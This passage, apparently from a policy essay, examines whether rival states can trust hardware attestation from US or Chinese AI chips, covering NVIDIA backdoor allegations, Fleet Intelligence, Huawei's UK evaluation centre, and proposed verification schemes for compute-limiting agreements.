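NVIDIA denied the suggestion the same day. A spokesperson said that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Tang 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). In a later post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the firm also argued that chips should never have such features. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* notes that the post used the Clipper Chip as a warning. The American government proposed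 this telephone encryption chip in 1993, and official agencies would have kept copies of the keys. Public opposition and a flaw found by a researcher helped defeat the proposal.

NVIDIA's denial could not prove to Beijing that its chips had no backdoor, because a firm under secret orders to install one would also deny it. But the Chinese regulator had not shown that the chips had one.

### Discouraged, approved and bought

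Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese officials had sent notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, but Beijing did not announce a ban. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told China's largest technology companies to stop buying another NVIDIA chip made for the Chinese market. In November Reuters reported that Beijing had ordered state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and those less than 30 per cent complete to remove any foreign chips.

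Washington meanwhile relaxed its own rules. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let NVIDIA sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent going to the US government, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports. In January the Commerce Department began judging applications case by case instead of refusing them by default.

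American approval did not guarantee that Beijing would let American chips in. DIGITIMES's *Nvidia excludes China from its outlook* reported that NVIDIA's finance chief was still unsure whether China would allow H200 imports after the firm had received American licences. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* cites congressional records showing that American firms received approval to sell about 880,000 less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, including H200s and a comparable chip from the American designer AMD. That figure does not show how many chips were delivered.

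Some sales did take place. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that NVIDIA earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026. At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved, although the revenue covers one quarter and may include other products. In November, NVIDIA said it had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China.

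Chinese companies were buying American processors a year after their government asked about backdoors in one. A large cloud company might reasonably decide it needs the computing power and can keep sensitive work elsewhere. Beijing's stronger advice for government and security work is consistent with this reasoning, because the loss *L* from a hidden weakness is much larger in a military computer than in one that recommends videos.

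### Software that reports a chip's location

In December 2025 NVIDIA announced optional software that would let customers monitor their processors. NVIDIA said the software was read-only and could not change how a chip operated, and promised to publish the code of the part that runs on customers' machines. The company repeated that its processors had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. It released the software, called Fleet Intelligence, for general use in 2026.

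NVIDIA says that Fleet Intelligence also performs attestation, and that a service the firm runs returns a pass or fail. These checks run daily or on request, but only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The H20 and H200 belong to the older Hopper generation, so the software could monitor but not attest them. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software judges location from server data and communication delays.

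On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI processors) outside the United States. Their records will support audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool already covered more than 100,000 processors and that NVIDIA said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the firm has not said how it will enforce the rule or penalise those who break it.

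The announcement came while American officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, had diverted restricted chips to China. Three days later, NVIDIA's chief executive testified at a public Senate hearing. Before the announcement, an industry group that included NVIDIA had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

The Chinese regulator's fears of 2025 therefore came partly true, though through software that customers install openly. The various functions are easy to confuse:

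| Function | Status on 4 December 2026 | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden means of tracking the H20 or shutting it down | Suspected | The regulator published no technical evidence, and NVIDIA denies that it exists |
| Signed checks of identity and firmware in Fleet Intelligence | Exists | Works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin processors |
| Software that estimates a processor's location | Exists | Compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States under NVIDIA's new policy; cannot disable a processor |
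| Tracking or inventory monitoring required by law for exported chips | Proposed | Part of the Chip Security Act |

A company that voluntarily installs the open version of Fleet Intelligence can remove it, but a neocloud that removes it may lose its supply of chips. The published code lets foreign customers check what the software collects and sends, but not the processor or the service that gives the pass or fail result.

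### The bill in December 2026

The Chip Security Act changed on its way through Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that this version did not require firms to add location tracking or remote shut-off, and that it accepted some existing business practices as security mechanisms. But Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, drawing on a release from the House committee on China, reported that the bill did require location verification. The two accounts may reflect different readings of a flexible text.

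The Senate then put the Act into its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland, citing people familiar with the talks, reports that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to keep it in the final package with minimal changes. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require that exported advanced chips have either location tracking or inventory monitoring to prevent diversion. Congress had not passed the package by 4 December, but it has passed a defence bill every year for decades.

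A related measure in the package would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Commerce Department had already issued a rule in mid-November restricting Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips in other countries.

Beijing's public criticism has focused on export controls. On 17 November a foreign ministry spokesman called the remote-access rule "economic coercion", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. On 4 December he warned against a "technological iron curtain", as Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports. He did not mention Fleet Intelligence in either remark. Chinese companies are turning to domestic chips, and Alibaba's chief executive has said that the firm is training its next flagship model on its own chips.

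### A British centre for Chinese equipment

Britain tried to make a foreign supplier's equipment acceptable by examining it. Huawei had been selling equipment to BT, the country's largest telephone company, since 2005. In 2010 it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury under an agreement with the government. The centre's staff examined Huawei's source code and products for weaknesses before and after British operators installed them. Huawei paid for the centre and employed the staff, who held British security clearances.

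Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected to that arrangement in 2013 because Huawei was in effect checking itself. The government responded by creating an oversight board in 2014, chaired by a senior official from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Huawei, government departments and telephone companies also had seats. The board's early annual reports found that the centre had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. In 2018 the board said it could offer only limited assurance, and in 2019 it repeated this and reported no material progress on the problems it had raised.

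One of those problems was matching source code to the program people actually run, which Wheeler's method addresses. Examining Huawei's source code helps only if the same code went into the software on British networks. The centre tried to check this by compiling the source code and comparing the result with the shipped program. But Huawei did not control its build process well enough for the centre to repeat it reliably, so a mismatch could result from either a disorderly build or deception. The 2019 report said that until Huawei corrected these flaws, nobody could be confident that the centre had examined the source code for the equipment in use.

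The board also found that one version of Huawei's software for a 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The copies came from four different versions, some with publicly known vulnerabilities. Huawei's products depended on an old version of an operating system from another supplier, which would soon stop supporting it.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), GCHQ's defensive branch, did not think the Chinese state had caused these defects. But the defects were still dangerous because any attacker might exploit them, and they made subversion harder to rule out.

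The centre was a stronger arrangement than any outsiders have for the H100, with source code, cleared staff, years to do the work and a vendor that wanted to keep its customers. It still could not complete a basic check, which supports premise 1 as a claim about what happens in practice. But much of the failure came from Huawei's poor engineering, and a firm that planned for inspection could make its builds repeatable. The check also covered only the software, not the chips it ran on.

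### Why Britain excluded Huawei

For several years Britain used Huawei's equipment while limiting the damage it could do. Operators kept it out of the most sensitive parts of their networks, and the NCSC advised them to use more than one supplier. In January 2020 the government applied the same approach to 5G. It barred "high-risk vendors", including Huawei, from the network's core, which directs traffic and handles customers' data, and capped their share of the rest at 35 per cent. In premise 4's terms, these rules reduced *L*, since nobody could reduce *p* very far.

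That policy lasted less than six months. In May 2020 the United States changed its export rules to stop Huawei from obtaining chips made with American technology. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar components, and that the agency could no longer be confident of managing the risk. In July the British government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. It accepted that its decisions on Huawei would delay the 5G network by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

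The British government's official reason was that American sanctions had changed Huawei's future supply chain. It did not claim to have found a Chinese backdoor, and it let operators keep Huawei equipment in their older networks. The products on sale in July were the same as in January. Ministers also faced pressure from Washington and a rebellion by members of their own party, and relations with Beijing had worsened over Hong Kong. We cannot tell how ministers would have treated the NCSC's advice without that pressure.

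The official reason matters for trust anchors regardless of the politics, because an evaluation applies to a particular product made in a particular way. If a new export rule forced NVIDIA to change its factory or redesign its security processor, a foreign government would have to repeat its evaluation. A state can therefore undermine confidence in a rival's equipment by disrupting its supply chain, as Washington did to Huawei.

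### China's own root of trust

China responded to an earlier American-led trust anchor, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), by writing its own standard. The TPM is a small component in most modern personal computers that stores keys and records measurements of the software a machine starts. A group of mostly American companies, including Intel, IBM and Microsoft, developed it. The manufacturer normally signs a certificate for each TPM's identity key, much as NVIDIA does for its processors.

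China had restricted foreign encryption products since 1999, and computer makers often sold machines there without a working TPM. In 2007 its State Cryptography Administration published the specification for a domestic alternative, the Trusted Cryptography Module. The module does a similar job with Chinese algorithms, now called SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encryption. Chinese firms make the modules, so the keys and certificates don't have to come from abroad.

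Replacing the module left other foreign components in place. A TPM is passive, so a Chinese module would record and sign any false measurements that an American processor sent it. Chinese engineers later developed a module that starts before the main processor and checks the start-up code itself. This partly solves the problem, although the main processor could still misbehave after the code passes the check.

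The split also narrowed over time. The second version of the TPM standard, published in 2014, lets manufacturers choose among algorithms, including China's SM2, SM3 and SM4. The Chinese company Nationz sells such TPMs. A government that objects to a foreign anchor may therefore accept a shared design if it can use its own algorithms and a domestic manufacturer. China would also find it easier to replace a cheap security module than an entire advanced AI processor.

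A desire to protect Chinese industry would explain this history as well as security concerns would. A domestic standard gave Chinese firms a protected market, and the encryption rules restricted foreign products whether or not anyone had found a flaw in them. But Germany, an American ally, also had doubts. In 2013 its Federal Office for Information Security warned that people running Windows 8 on a computer with a TPM could lose some control over their machines, though it noted that the combination could also improve security for some users.

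### Windows for Chinese officials

China moved from inspecting Windows to adapting it and then towards replacing it. In 2003 Microsoft gave a Chinese government laboratory access to Windows source code, under a programme it offered to many governments. In 2014 China barred Windows 8 from central government purchases. Xinhua, the state news agency, linked the decision to the end of Microsoft's support for Windows XP, which had left many Chinese computers without security updates. Even with access to the source code, officials still depended on a foreign company for repairs.

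Microsoft then formed a joint venture with China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company that also makes military electronics and held the majority of the venture's shares. In 2017 they presented Windows 10 China Government Edition. Microsoft said the edition removed features officials did not need, such as OneDrive file storage, managed the data that computers sent and the updates they received, and let the government use its own encryption algorithms. China's customs service and the city of Shanghai were among the first to test it.

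The edition gave Beijing influence over several points where a foreign supplier could cause harm. Officials' computers no longer had to get updates straight from Microsoft or use its encryption to protect files. But Microsoft still wrote the operating system, and most of the computers still had Intel or AMD processors.

Beijing had not accepted this as permanent. In 2019 the Financial Times reported an order for government offices to remove foreign hardware and software within three years. In December 2023 a Chinese testing agency published lists of approved processors and operating systems for government buyers, all from Chinese companies. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that accompanying guidelines aimed to phase out Intel and AMD processors and sideline Windows.

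Beijing therefore accepted an adapted version of a rival's product while Chinese alternatives were weak, and tightened its rules as those alternatives improved. If it treats AI processors the same way, China's purchases of H200s reflect its current need, and are weak evidence that it will still want them once Huawei's chips catch up.

### Security and other motives

In each case the government that announced a security concern also had something else to gain. Chinese chip companies benefit when officials discourage purchases of the H20. Raising doubts about the chip also gave Beijing leverage in trade talks with Washington. National pride may have contributed, because American officials had described the H20 as far from NVIDIA's best and said selling it could restrain Huawei's growth. The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders found some of these remarks insulting.

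One way to distinguish genuine caution from other motives is to check whether restrictions get stricter as the possible harm increases. By that measure, the advice against using the H20, which mainly concerned government and security work, looks like genuine caution. China's treatment of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, looks less cautious. In 2023 China's internet regulator announced that Micron had failed a security review and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying its products, without publishing the technical reasons. A memory chip is a less obvious place for a backdoor than a processor that holds keys and runs the customer's work, yet the restriction on Micron was harsher. Retaliation is a plausible explanation, because the decision came seven months after Washington sharply restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

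American policy also mixes security with commercial interests. Washington justifies its limits on chip sales on national security grounds, yet it agreed to allow sales of the H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. Congress has also barred federal agencies from buying products that contain chips from three Chinese manufacturers, starting in December 2027. The ban reduces the government's exposure to Chinese subversion and helps the manufacturers' competitors.

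A government's decision to refuse or buy hardware does not reliably show its actual estimate of *p*, because its motives are mixed. Its security concerns may still be valid.

### Buying a chip and believing its reports

In most of these cases, a government was deciding whether to run foreign equipment at home. The danger is that the equipment will leak data or stop working. The buyer can limit this risk by keeping secret work on other machines, disconnecting a data centre from outside networks or buying from several suppliers. Britain took some of these measures for a decade, and Chinese companies could do the same with H200s.

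None of these precautions would help the official in Beijing decide whether a chip in Texas has counted its training accurately. She does not control the Texas data centre, and she cannot keep the sensitive part of the job off the chip, because she needs the chip to do the count. No government in these cases treated a signature from a rival's hardware as proof that the rival was keeping a promise. Whether China buys NVIDIA chips is therefore weak evidence of whether Beijing would believe American compliance reports.

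Fleet Intelligence comes closer, since it uses signed reports to check whether companies are obeying a rule. But the government relying on those reports is American, as is the company that designed the chips, installed the keys and runs the service that checks the evidence. Washington is asking an American firm to check foreign customers, so it has little reason to fear that the maker's state will deceive it.

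The foreign customers have little choice. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with customers in Malaysia. If installing the tool helps them get approval for chips, he said, "By all means, we're going to do it." He needs only Washington to believe the reports, while his customers carry the risk that the software reveals too much.

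The positions would be reversed for Beijing. If a Chinese inspector used Fleet Intelligence to check the Texas data centre, she would depend on a chip with an American key for the evidence and on a service run by NVIDIA for the result.

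## What the argument rules out and what it leaves possible

Suppose all four premises are true of NVIDIA's chips: Beijing cannot check the anchor, Washington can secretly make its firms subvert it, Washington has a reason to do so, and the stakes are too high to ignore the risk. How much this rules out depends on who holds the chips and who checks them.

### American chips in a Chinese data centre

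If the United States read training counts from NVIDIA processors in a data centre near Shenzhen, it would have little reason to fear that American firms had rigged the counts in China's favour, so the argument does not apply to the accuracy of the reports. China still couldn't rule out that the processors leak information or contain a hidden off switch.

But China controls the building. It can cut the processors off from outside networks and let reports leave only through equipment it made that records every message. It can insist on a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature per message, which closes the channel that Simmons found. An off switch set for a certain date would still work, so China would be wise to keep its army and power grid on other chips. China can take all these precautions, though they cost money and use computing power.

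Washington could also use a copied key to forge a report that China had broken the limit, perhaps as an excuse to leave the agreement. China's own record of outgoing messages would help it dispute the report, and the agreement could require an inspection before any penalty.

Washington has more to fear from the data centre's operator, who can work on the machines for years in private. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server can obtain attestation keys that pass as genuine, even for work that NVIDIA's protected mode is supposed to cover. Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope, and researchers who build on attestation often exclude them too. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for proving facts about large AI models, assumes that the H100 is trustworthy and excludes physical attacks such as swapping processors. A company renting computers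 can accept both assumptions, but Beijing would reject the first and Washington the second.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that attackers need direct access to the machine, so cloud providers' closely guarded data centres are harder to attack. But the guards at a data centre in Shenzhen would work for the party under suspicion. Washington would therefore need its own cameras, seals or inspectors there, even if everyone agreed that the anchor was trustworthy.

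The agreement could make a stolen key less useful by having Washington keep a list of declared chips and expect a separate report from each. An operator who wanted to hide a large training run would then have to falsify reports from thousands of chips, whereas one key might be enough if Washington accepted a report from any genuine chip.

### American chips in an American data centre

The argument is strongest in the Texas example, because Washington has power over both the firms that make the chips and the company that runs them, and would gain from a false report. China cannot isolate a machine it doesn't hold. The operator also has physical access to the machine, so even a trustworthy anchor from NVIDIA would not be enough to satisfy China.

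Extra signatures are little help to a rival state if the signing firms are all from the same country. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes servers in which the remote party checks an Intel report on the main processor and an NVIDIA report on the AI processor. The American government has legal power over both firms, though a thief might find it harder to corrupt two firms than one.

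Inspecting the chips would not reveal a copied key, so the threat of a penalty would deter Washington only if it expected somebody to report the copying. China therefore has no good reason to base the agreement on such reports alone.

The reports would still be useful as declarations. A signed count commits Washington to a figure, and if electricity records suggest twice as much work, American officials will have more to explain than if they had said nothing.

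### A third country's cloud

American chips also sit in Malaysia and other countries that belong to neither side. Washington already checks some of these chips through NVIDIA. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cites Bloomberg, the firm first required South-East Asian cloud companies to join Fleet Intelligence to become official partners. Other customers could still decline, and NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every user of the software.

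TechRadar reports that NVIDIA will also send inspectors to check sites in person, even though it made the chips, installed their keys and wrote the software. Beijing is unlikely to accept less than in-person inspection for machines in Texas.

Suppose Beijing wants to know whether an American company has trained a forbidden model in Malaysia. The chips' signatures are still American, so by the same argument Beijing could not rely on them alone. But Washington does not control the data center, and Malaysia could share electricity records or admit Chinese inspectors. How far Beijing could trust this help would depend on how much pressure Washington could put on Malaysia, which needs American chips. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement would need commitments from every state that hosts large amounts of AI computing, since such a state could break the rules itself or rent computers to someone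 who did.

Malaysia would have its own worries about leaks and shut-off. But it is not America's rival, so premise 3 gives Malaysia less reason than China to expect subversion.

### Chinese chips

The same reasoning applies to chips with a Chinese anchor. Baker and colleagues include Huawei among the firms that have built or announced protected modes for their AI chips. American officials reading signed counts from Huawei chips in Shenzhen would be in the same position as the official in Beijing who reads reports from Texas. If an American data centre ran Huawei chips, Washington would worry that they could leak data or be shut off, though few American companies are likely to buy them.

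| Anchor | Data centre | Checker | Main fears | Effect of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | China | United States | China fears leaks, shut-off and forged accusations; the United States fears tampering by the operator | Raises the cost |
| American | United States | China | China fears false reports | Defeats reliance on the reports alone |
| American | Third country | United States | The host fears leaks and shut-off; the United States fears tampering | Raises the cost |
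| American | Third country | China | China fears false reports about American customers | Defeats reliance on the reports alone, but the host may supply other evidence |
| Chinese | United States | China | The United States fears leaks, shut-off and forged accusations; China fears tampering | Raises the cost |
| Chinese | China | United States | The United States fears false reports | Defeats reliance on the reports alone |
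| Chinese | Third country | United States | The United States fears false reports about Chinese customers | Defeats reliance on the reports alone, but the host may supply other evidence |

China's move towards domestic chips makes the argument more important, because each government may end up reading reports signed by the other's chips in the other's data centres. American chips in China at least give Washington reports that it has some reason to believe, and it would lose that advantage if exports stopped.

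### From one anchor to every technical check

Some technical checks do not depend on one state's anchor, so the argument does not rule out rivals verifying an AI agreement by technical means.

Some checks don't use a trust anchor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes inspections that governments could start immediately, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. It also proposes limiting how fast groups of chips can communicate. In its example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a slow link to the outside. That link can carry a model's written answers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange while training a model together.

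At 10^15 operations a second each, roughly an H100's peak speed, 128 chips would need about 25 years to perform 10^26 operations. Inspectors could enforce the limit by checking cables and network equipment, without reading any code or trusting any chip. But researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication between chips, so a link that is too slow for training today may be fast enough later.

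The same work calls mutually trusted computers "a tall order" but argues that physical access can often replace them. Other researchers have proposed designs that keep the computers but change whom each side has to trust.

### Checks outside the chip

Baker and colleagues list untrusted supply chains among six obstacles to confidence in an AI chip's own security features. They think disclosing and inspecting the design might overcome this obstacle, but they don't rely on it, because the chip's features are only one of six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect a violation on its own.

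Two layers use separate equipment. Network taps would record a sample of the data that chips exchange, so that inspectors could look for undeclared work. Sensors would measure quantities such as power use, while trusted computers repeated part of the declared work to check whether the results matched. The remaining three layers depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary espionage.

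Separate equipment avoids much of the supply-chain problem because China could build its own sensors for use in Texas. The sensors could be simple because they wouldn't also have to train models. But an American operator would worry that a Chinese sensor could be used for spying. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on one simple design. The operator would scan the devices and physically limit what they could send, and the verifier would put them in sealed casings and open some at random.

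The verifier would supply and run the computers that repeat the work, while the prover would control the room around them, block radio signals and search people as they leave. The prover's staff would escort inspectors, as in nuclear arms control.

Measurements from outside are imprecise. If sensors could estimate the activity of a site with 100,000 chips only to within 5 per cent, the work of 5,000 chips could go unexplained, enough for a large-scale project. Taps on encrypted data reveal little unless the operator shares the key. The most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign hardware that sits next to the chips.

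Several layers are better than one only if they can fail separately. Three independent layers, each with a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation, would together have an 87.5 per cent chance. If one corrupt site manager could defeat all three, the chance might be no better than 50 per cent. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that depend on people are closer to ready, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are.

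### Two processors that must agree

Aarne and Petrie treat paired processors as an option for blocs that cannot agree on one trusted design. Each bloc would design and manufacture its own security processor to a shared specification, and all relevant data would pass through both. If their outputs differed, the device would lock down.

In Texas, an American and a Chinese processor would each count the training operations. This is better than putting two signatures on one meter's count, because a false count would have to get past both processors. Washington could order an American firm to rig the American processor, but it would have to break into the Chinese one without leaving evidence.

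Beijing earlier put the chance that Washington would try to cheat at 20 per cent. If Washington could always succeed against an American anchor, *p* would be 20 per cent. If it could defeat the Chinese processor in only one attempt in ten, *p* would fall to 2 per cent. The real success rate is unknown because nobody has built the device.

A third country could also trust the pair if the two blocs did not collude. This is a considerable advantage for governments that make no advanced chips and would otherwise have to choose which bloc's anchor to trust.

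The design could give China the kind of off switch that Beijing fears from the Americans. If a mismatch locks the device, China could shut down the Texas data centre by making its own processor cause a mismatch. Withholding the report and starting an investigation would be safer, although the operator could then stop the reports by deliberately causing a mismatch. Both processors would also see the operator's data, so the Americans would have to control everything the Chinese processor could send.

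Something also has to compare the two outputs, and both sides must trust the casing that protects it. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's casing inside the other's. Alternatively, each bloc could make the casings for its rival's AI chips, which would give it a strong reason to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie do not work out how to connect the processors, but they suggest that doubling the security hardware might raise its cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the price of the AI chip. For 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, the extra 5 per cent would come to $150 million.

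### Each side relying on its own chips

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* accepts almost all of the argument against foreign anchors. The draft treats every foreign-made processor as untrusted, even after inspection, and recommends that researchers give low priority to building chips that two rivals could both trust. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify a device for part of such a system. They cite a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single way of checking a chip gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent.

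In Texas, the system would work roughly like this:

1. Chinese-made taps compute hashes of the data entering and leaving the data centre. Only the hashes go to Beijing, and the operator keeps the data.
2. A splitter made of fused glass fibres gives the American operator an identical copy of the outgoing signal. The operator recomputes the hashes to confirm that the taps are sending nothing else.
3. American equipment receives the signal and sends it on with new timing, which removes any message hidden in the light or its rhythm. Another splitter lets the Chinese side confirm that the hashes have not changed.
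4. Beijing later picks some hashes at random, and the operator feeds the matching data into an isolated room inside the data centre.
5. At least three small groups of computers in that room check the data and repeat the work. The United States trusts one group, China another and a third party the last. A result leaves only if they agree.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator who misreports one record in 1,000, however large the data centre is. The procedure doesn't depend on NVIDIA's signature, so Beijing could accept all four premises about NVIDIA's anchor and still get evidence from Texas.

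The isolated room needs fast processors to repeat heavy computations, and these may have to be foreign. The draft proposes that a small, trusted device give the fast processor the inputs but withhold the operator's claimed answer, so that a compromised processor cannot copy it. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, warning that a backdoor could compromise tests on the same kind of chip the prover uses. They suggest also running the prover's code on the verifier's own hardware.

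Taps at the boundary cannot stop a secret training run inside the building, but they can make it hard to get the results out. According to the draft, keeping hidden channels below kilobits a second is much more realistic than removing them altogether. At one kilobit a second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. But the same channel could carry almost 11 million characters of text a day, so someone could keep a secret model in the building and send out its answers.

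### What both sides would still have to trust

Both governments would have to accept the glass splitters and one-way links. These are much easier to examine than a processor because they contain no logic, and inspectors could take one to a laboratory at short notice. The two sides would also have to be sure that no cable bypassed the taps and that nobody carried a storage drive out. This requires cameras, a guarded perimeter and regular visits by inspectors, any of whom a government might bribe. The draft suggests that inspection teams include people from different backgrounds who watch one another.

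The system requires less trust in chips, but it shifts part of that trust to guards and inspectors. Beijing can at least choose its own inspectors, which it can't do with NVIDIA's engineers.

None of these arrangements has had a realistic trial. Cankaya and colleagues offer a specification and expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The draft doesn't settle how to install and power the equipment securely, or what kind of alarm would still work if the processors disagreed. Commenters objected that automated screening would produce many false alarms and a cheat could hide among them.

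The specification also concentrates on data centres that answer customers' requests, whereas the agreement in the example limits training. In a comment, the draft's author suggested starting with finished models in use, and auditing new models after training until methods for checking training itself are ready. One reader objected that training is harder to repeat exactly and that these audits would produce the most ambiguous findings. A limit of 10^26 operations would therefore depend most on the least developed part of the system.

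These checks apply only to data centres that the verifier knows about. When a reader pointed out that the draft needed a trusted way to track chips, its author agreed but left the problem out of scope. Baker and colleagues would follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, using inspections and perhaps cameras. That would be simplest for new chips. For chips already sold, inspectors would have to find out where they are and who owns them.
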